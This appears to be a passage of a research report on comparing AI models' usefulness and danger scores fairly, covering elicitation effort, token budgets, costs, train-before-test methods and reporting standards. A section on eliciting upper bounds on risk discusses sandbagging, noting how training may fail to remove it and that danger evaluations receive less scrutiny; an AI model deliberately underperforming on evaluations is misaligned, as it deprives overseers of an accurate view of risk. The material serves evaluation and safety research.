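On practice tasks, METR's guidelines require testers to give the model at least step-by-step reasoning, a command line and some way to manage long tasks. The testers then look for the most important causes of failure, fix what they can and try again. They can stop once they have fixed all the spurious failures and dealt with every other major kind or, if new kinds keep appearing, once they have dealt with the five most important.

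Two teams that follow this rule may need very different amounts of time, but they should stop at a similar point. Giving both teams a week would leave more easy fixes undone in the domain that had received less earlier work. A team with only brief access to a model may be unable to follow the rule. For example, METR apparently could not resolve the spurious failures it found with OpenAI's o1 in ten days.

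AISI's elicitation checklist covers similar topics and adds advice on designing the experiment. Testers should choose a suitable baseline and a specific type of analysis, run a pilot study and keep test material out of the practice data. They should fix obvious failures, check that the model uses its tools properly and try every prompting technique that could help. AISI's researchers also record techniques that did not work, so that colleagues do not repeat them. These records would also help with a comparison, because a successful prompt alone does not show how many others a team tried first.

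Testers should fix spurious failures in both capability benchmarks and danger evaluations. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 research tasks and 50 of 100 hacking tasks, and 10 of the failures in each set occur because the model stops to ask a nonexistent user for permission. If testers fix this problem only in the hacking runs, and those 10 runs then succeed, the model scores 50% on research and 60% on hacking.

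METR gives some signs that a failure of this kind is spurious: an attentive person without expert knowledge could notice and correct it, it happens repeatedly, and it mostly goes in the same direction. Testers may fix the problem and rerun the task, correct the mistake and let the model continue, or count the run as a success. Rerunning is the safest choice for a comparison, because the model might have failed later for a real reason.

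All this takes a lot of labour, as METR acknowledges in *Resources*, an overview of its evaluation materials. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* calls manual repairs impractical across hundreds of tasks but feasible in small samples. Testers could compromise by reading a random sample of failures from each side. If 10 of 40 failed hacking runs are spurious but only 2 of 40 failed research runs are, the hacking score is too low relative to the research score, and testers can estimate by how much.

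Successes can also be spurious, for example when a bug gives a wrong answer full marks. METR sets a higher standard for removing these, because a developer could otherwise make a model look safer by dismissing its successes. Testers may change and rerun such a task only if there is a clear bug or a new human attempt shows the task has become much easier. To exclude a task because the model memorised it, they need more than a high score; they need specific evidence, such as long verbatim quotations from a known solution. These rules are sensible for a danger evaluation, but applying them only there would raise the danger score relative to the research score.

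METR also lists warning signs that testers can look for in both domains:

- The model often fails even the easy tasks, which suggests poor elicitation.
- It sometimes solves very hard tasks, which suggests that lucky guesses can succeed.
- Its score is much higher on the practice tasks than on the test tasks, which suggests that the testers fitted their methods too closely to the practice set.
- Its score falls noticeably after testers exclude or repeat runs, which suggests that someone is manipulating the result.

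If a warning sign appears in only one domain, the two scores are probably not comparable.

A more direct check uses a password-locked model, which is trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. METR suggests running the whole evaluation on such a model to see whether the testers can recover its full ability without the password. The same method could test whether elicitation is equally good in two domains. Suppose the lock lowers a model's score from 60% to 20% in both coding and hacking. If the testers bring coding back to 58% but hacking only to 35%, their methods work less well for hacking. An artificial lock may be easier or harder to remove than the obstacles in an ordinary model, so this would test the testers' methods but could not be used to correct the final scores.

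### Choosing the budgets

Testers should report the score at every level of effort they tried, for both the capability benchmark and the danger evaluation, and how fast each score was still rising at the largest budget. Suppose a model's research score has levelled off at 70%, while its hacking score is 55% and still gains 12 points with each tenfold increase in tokens. These results do not show that the model is better at research, because the hacking score is only a lower bound on its ability.

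AISI wants to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model's reach, the share of tasks it solves in at least two runs, has stopped rising. In July 2026 AISI was still working on the definition and gave no values. For example, reach on research tasks might stop rising at 5 million tokens, while reach on hacking tasks is 40% at 10 million, 55% at 50 million and still 55% at 100 million. Then 5 million tokens would be enough to measure reach on research tasks, but measuring reach on hacking tasks would take about 50 million.

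AISI also reports reliability, which is how often a model solves the tasks within its reach. A model can stop reaching new tasks while still becoming more reliable on those it already solves. An 80% time horizon depends on both reach and reliability, so testers should check that both have levelled off.

A token budget that is too small can hide most of what a model can do. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) reports that one model passed only 1 of 48 construction runs with a limit of 115,000 output tokens, typically failing because it used up the budget before writing anything. With 230,000 tokens, it passed 32 of 62. When a run ends at the limit, the cause may be the budget, the way the model works with its tools, or both, and testers have to raise the limit to find out.

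The experiment also included a small control batch in which the instructions still gave the limit as 115,000 tokens but the software allowed 230,000. The model passed all 4 runs, compared with 1 of 8 earlier on the same tasks, so the real limit seems to have mattered more than the stated one. However, when the software showed the agent how much of its budget remained, the agent used this to stop in time, so both sides of a comparison should get the same notice.

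Evaluators also need to test a range of limits on how many answers a model may submit. McFadyen and colleagues found that three answers were enough to get 90% of the benefit of resubmission on FrontierMath and HealthBench, while Humanity's Last Exam required 12 or 13. TerminalBench required 5 with feedback and 14 without. Setting the limit at three for every benchmark would therefore be nearly enough for some but restrictive for others.

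Testers comparing the gains from a new technique should start from similar points on the two effort curves, because of the starting-point effect. They could also test the technique at several budgets. If it improves hacking much more than research at 1 million tokens but improves both equally at 50 million, the difference at 1 million is weak evidence of what later techniques will do.

Growth should be checked on individual tasks as well as on averages. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. A small set of matched tasks could by chance include many such tasks on one side of the comparison and few on the other.

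### What a fair comparison would cost

At AISI's average of $10 per run, five runs on each of its 71 hacking challenges would cost about $3,550 per model. Adding a matching set of research tasks at the same price would bring the total to about $7,100 per model, or $42,600 for six models.

The real cost could be much higher. The $10 average comes from a subset of AISI's tasks and from models released by November 2025. If every run cost $60, AISI's reported upper limit, the hacking half alone would cost $21,300 per model. Research tasks that involve training other models would also need computing power beyond the tokens.

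Testers can save money by stopping early once the result is clear. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that ends sampling when the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In tests on public benchmarks, it saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without affecting the estimated scores. The savings would probably be smaller here, because the plan has only five runs per task.

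The tool collects more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, since a danger evaluation may be meant to detect a single rare success. The two scores should be equally precise, so a fair comparison may need more hacking runs than research runs.

Precision also depends on the number of tasks. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 research tasks and 50 of 100 hacking tasks. The difference is 10 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 24 if each result is independent. With 400 tasks of each kind and the same success rates, it would run from about 3 to 17. Repeating the same 100 tasks many times gives a more precise estimate of each task's success rate, but does not show whether a different 100 tasks would give the same result.

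Building tasks, timing humans on them and reading through failed runs will usually cost more than the tokens. METR intended its 2024 protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month. Spending $3,550 or even $21,300 on the runs is small by comparison, so the price of tokens is a poor reason to give only one domain an ample token budget.

### Equal training before the test

None of these steps removes the advantage of a domain that the developer trained on heavily before release. One proposed solution is to train every model on the type of task before testing it.

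Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tried this with 56 base models, which have had no separate chat training. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. To compare newer and older models, they fitted this equation:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r + error

A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in pretraining, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. Models only guess below the point c, and accuracy rises at the rate α above it. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at the same computing power.

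The newer models' advantage was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model on the same material, about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The advantage fell to about half a point on each test and was no longer statistically significant. The older models had improved much more, which suggests that the newer ones had already been trained on this kind of task.

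They also recreated the effect deliberately by training one copy of each older model on the practice material, which gave those copies an advantage of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. After both groups were trained further, the difference shrank to 0.6 points. This is strong evidence that equal preparation can remove an advantage that comes from unequal preparation, at least on short questions.

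Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse, to measure how well pairs of benchmarks agreed on the order of the models. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after the models received equal training. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks then agreed on which of two models was better about 88% of the time, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

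These results suggest that some apparent differences between abilities come from uneven preparation. However, τ is a rank correlation, so it cannot show whether research and hacking abilities rise at the same rate. The models also had at most 14 billion parameters, and the benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice tests, very unlike the long tasks that matter here.

The choice of training material can also make the comparison unfair. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one small model on 1,000 examples from different mathematics collections. Its accuracy on one test varied by over 16% depending on the collection. A tester who found a good collection for coding and a poor one for hacking would bring back the unequal effort that the training was supposed to remove.

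Wang and Heckel's alternative needs only one question with a known answer. The method first trains the model on that question with reinforcement learning. The model then answers each of the benchmark's other questions many times, and the training rewards the most common answer to each, so nobody has to supply the correct ones. In a group of mathematics models, the fine-tuned versions originally scored 27 points higher than their base model on average, but this gap nearly disappeared after all of them received the new training. Models trained on a stronger model's answers kept some advantage, so the method does not make every model score the same.

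To compare usefulness and danger this way, testers would train one model on practice tasks from both domains until neither score improved much. Using equal numbers of examples would not be enough, because the developer may already have trained the model on far more coding tasks. Rewarding the most common answer would be hard for a long cyberattack, because two successful attempts may have little in common. The method can also fail when the model is initially too weak to produce meaningful answers.

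The greater difficulty is that training on dangerous tasks can make a model more dangerous. Such training requires hazardous practice material and produces a modified model that someone could steal. Training without an answer key reduces the need for hazardous material but not the risk of theft. Only a developer or trusted evaluator with strong security should attempt this, and they should delete the modified model afterwards. Testers could instead train on less harmful tasks, such as finding flaws in invented software or planning laboratory work with harmless organisms, but they would then have to show that improvement on these tasks carries over to the dangerous skill.

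### When elicitation sets an upper limit on risk

Equalizing the remaining return on elicitation effort is useful only if a plateau in scores is good evidence of what a model can do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out the conditions under which an evaluation can place an upper limit on the harm a model might do. It distinguishes two uses of elicitation that rely on different assumptions.

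The first is to estimate an upper limit on what human attackers could get from the model. Testers play the attackers, and the limit holds if the testers are at least as capable as the people they stand in for. A hundred full-time contractors might reasonably stand in for terrorists who act alone, but not for the whole machine-learning research community, which may develop much better techniques after the test. A developer that keeps a model on secure servers can repeat the test as techniques improve and respond to the results. Once the weights are public, it can no longer withdraw the model.

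The second is to limit what the model itself might do in use, even if it performs worse during the test. The most worrying reason for such a difference is sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. A developer can argue that the model is unlikely to sandbag, or it can train the model on the task and argue that this removes any sandbagging. The second argument needs all of the following to be true:

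- If the model would sandbag on the test tasks, it would also sandbag on the training tasks.
- The training gives a lower reward for sandbagging.
- Training actually removes behaviour that lowers the reward.

Each can fail. If a developer randomly splits ten dangerous tasks evenly between a training set and a test set, and the model sandbags on only one task, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test set, so the model is never trained on it. The reward may also fail to punish sandbagging if graders cannot recognise the model's best performance. Training a model to imitate humans might hold it back, because models often work differently from humans. On RE-Bench, for example, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants did.

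Training directly on the test task may also teach the model a new skill instead of eliciting one it already has. Training on less similar tasks avoids this but makes it easier for the model to sandbag only on the test.

Sandbagging could also affect capability benchmarks and danger evaluations unequally. Redwood Research points out that if a model sandbagged its research ability in general, many engineers would be working to improve that ability. A rare dangerous skill gets much less of this attention, and testers may have no clear idea how well the model should do. Research scores are therefore less likely than danger scores to fall far below a model's real ability. Redwood Research thought that the models of its time were not capable enough for targeted sandbagging, but that judgement needs to be tested again for much stronger models.

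Even without sandbagging, a plateau shows only the limit of the techniques the testers tried. In Project Zero's hacking tests, better tools helped GPT-4 Turbo far more than extra attempts did, so a tester who only added attempts might have concluded that the model had reached its limit.

METR sets a more modest standard, under which testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically and don't think another team could improve it significantly. They don't have to prove that no such method exists, because a team that tried 100 strategies might find a large improvement within a week. METR recommends checking these declarations later by letting another team try to improve performance.

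### What the testers should publish

Readers can judge whether elicitation effort was equal only if the report describes that effort. AISI asks evaluators to disclose their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time. McFadyen and colleagues want reports to give scores across a range of budgets, describe the test conditions explicitly, and compare successive models over the same range. METR asks that reports describe why the model failed in each imperfect test run and explain any warning signs.

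For a comparison of usefulness and danger, the report needs this information for both sides:

- the exact model version and its active safeguards
- the scaffold, the tools and any information about the remaining budget
- all limits, and the share of runs that reached them
- the number of attempts and answers, and the feedback on each answer
- the engineering time and any training on practice tasks
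- the treatment of spurious failures, cheating and memorised answers
- the full effort curves, with the slopes at the largest budget.

Published reports usually fall well short of this, and most of those that McFadyen and colleagues checked did not even state a token limit. Developers may have good reason to withhold the prompts and tools that made a model better at hacking, since attackers could copy them. Developers could still publish the budgets, the number of engineering hours and the kinds of techniques they used, and show the withheld material to an outside evaluator.

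An independent reviewer could then check the failures too. Under METR's guidelines, a third party can read the transcripts of the test runs and confirm that each failure was real, involved a tradeoff or had not appeared in practice. A reviewer who reads transcripts from both domains can also see whether the testers gave the model the benefit of the doubt more often in one.
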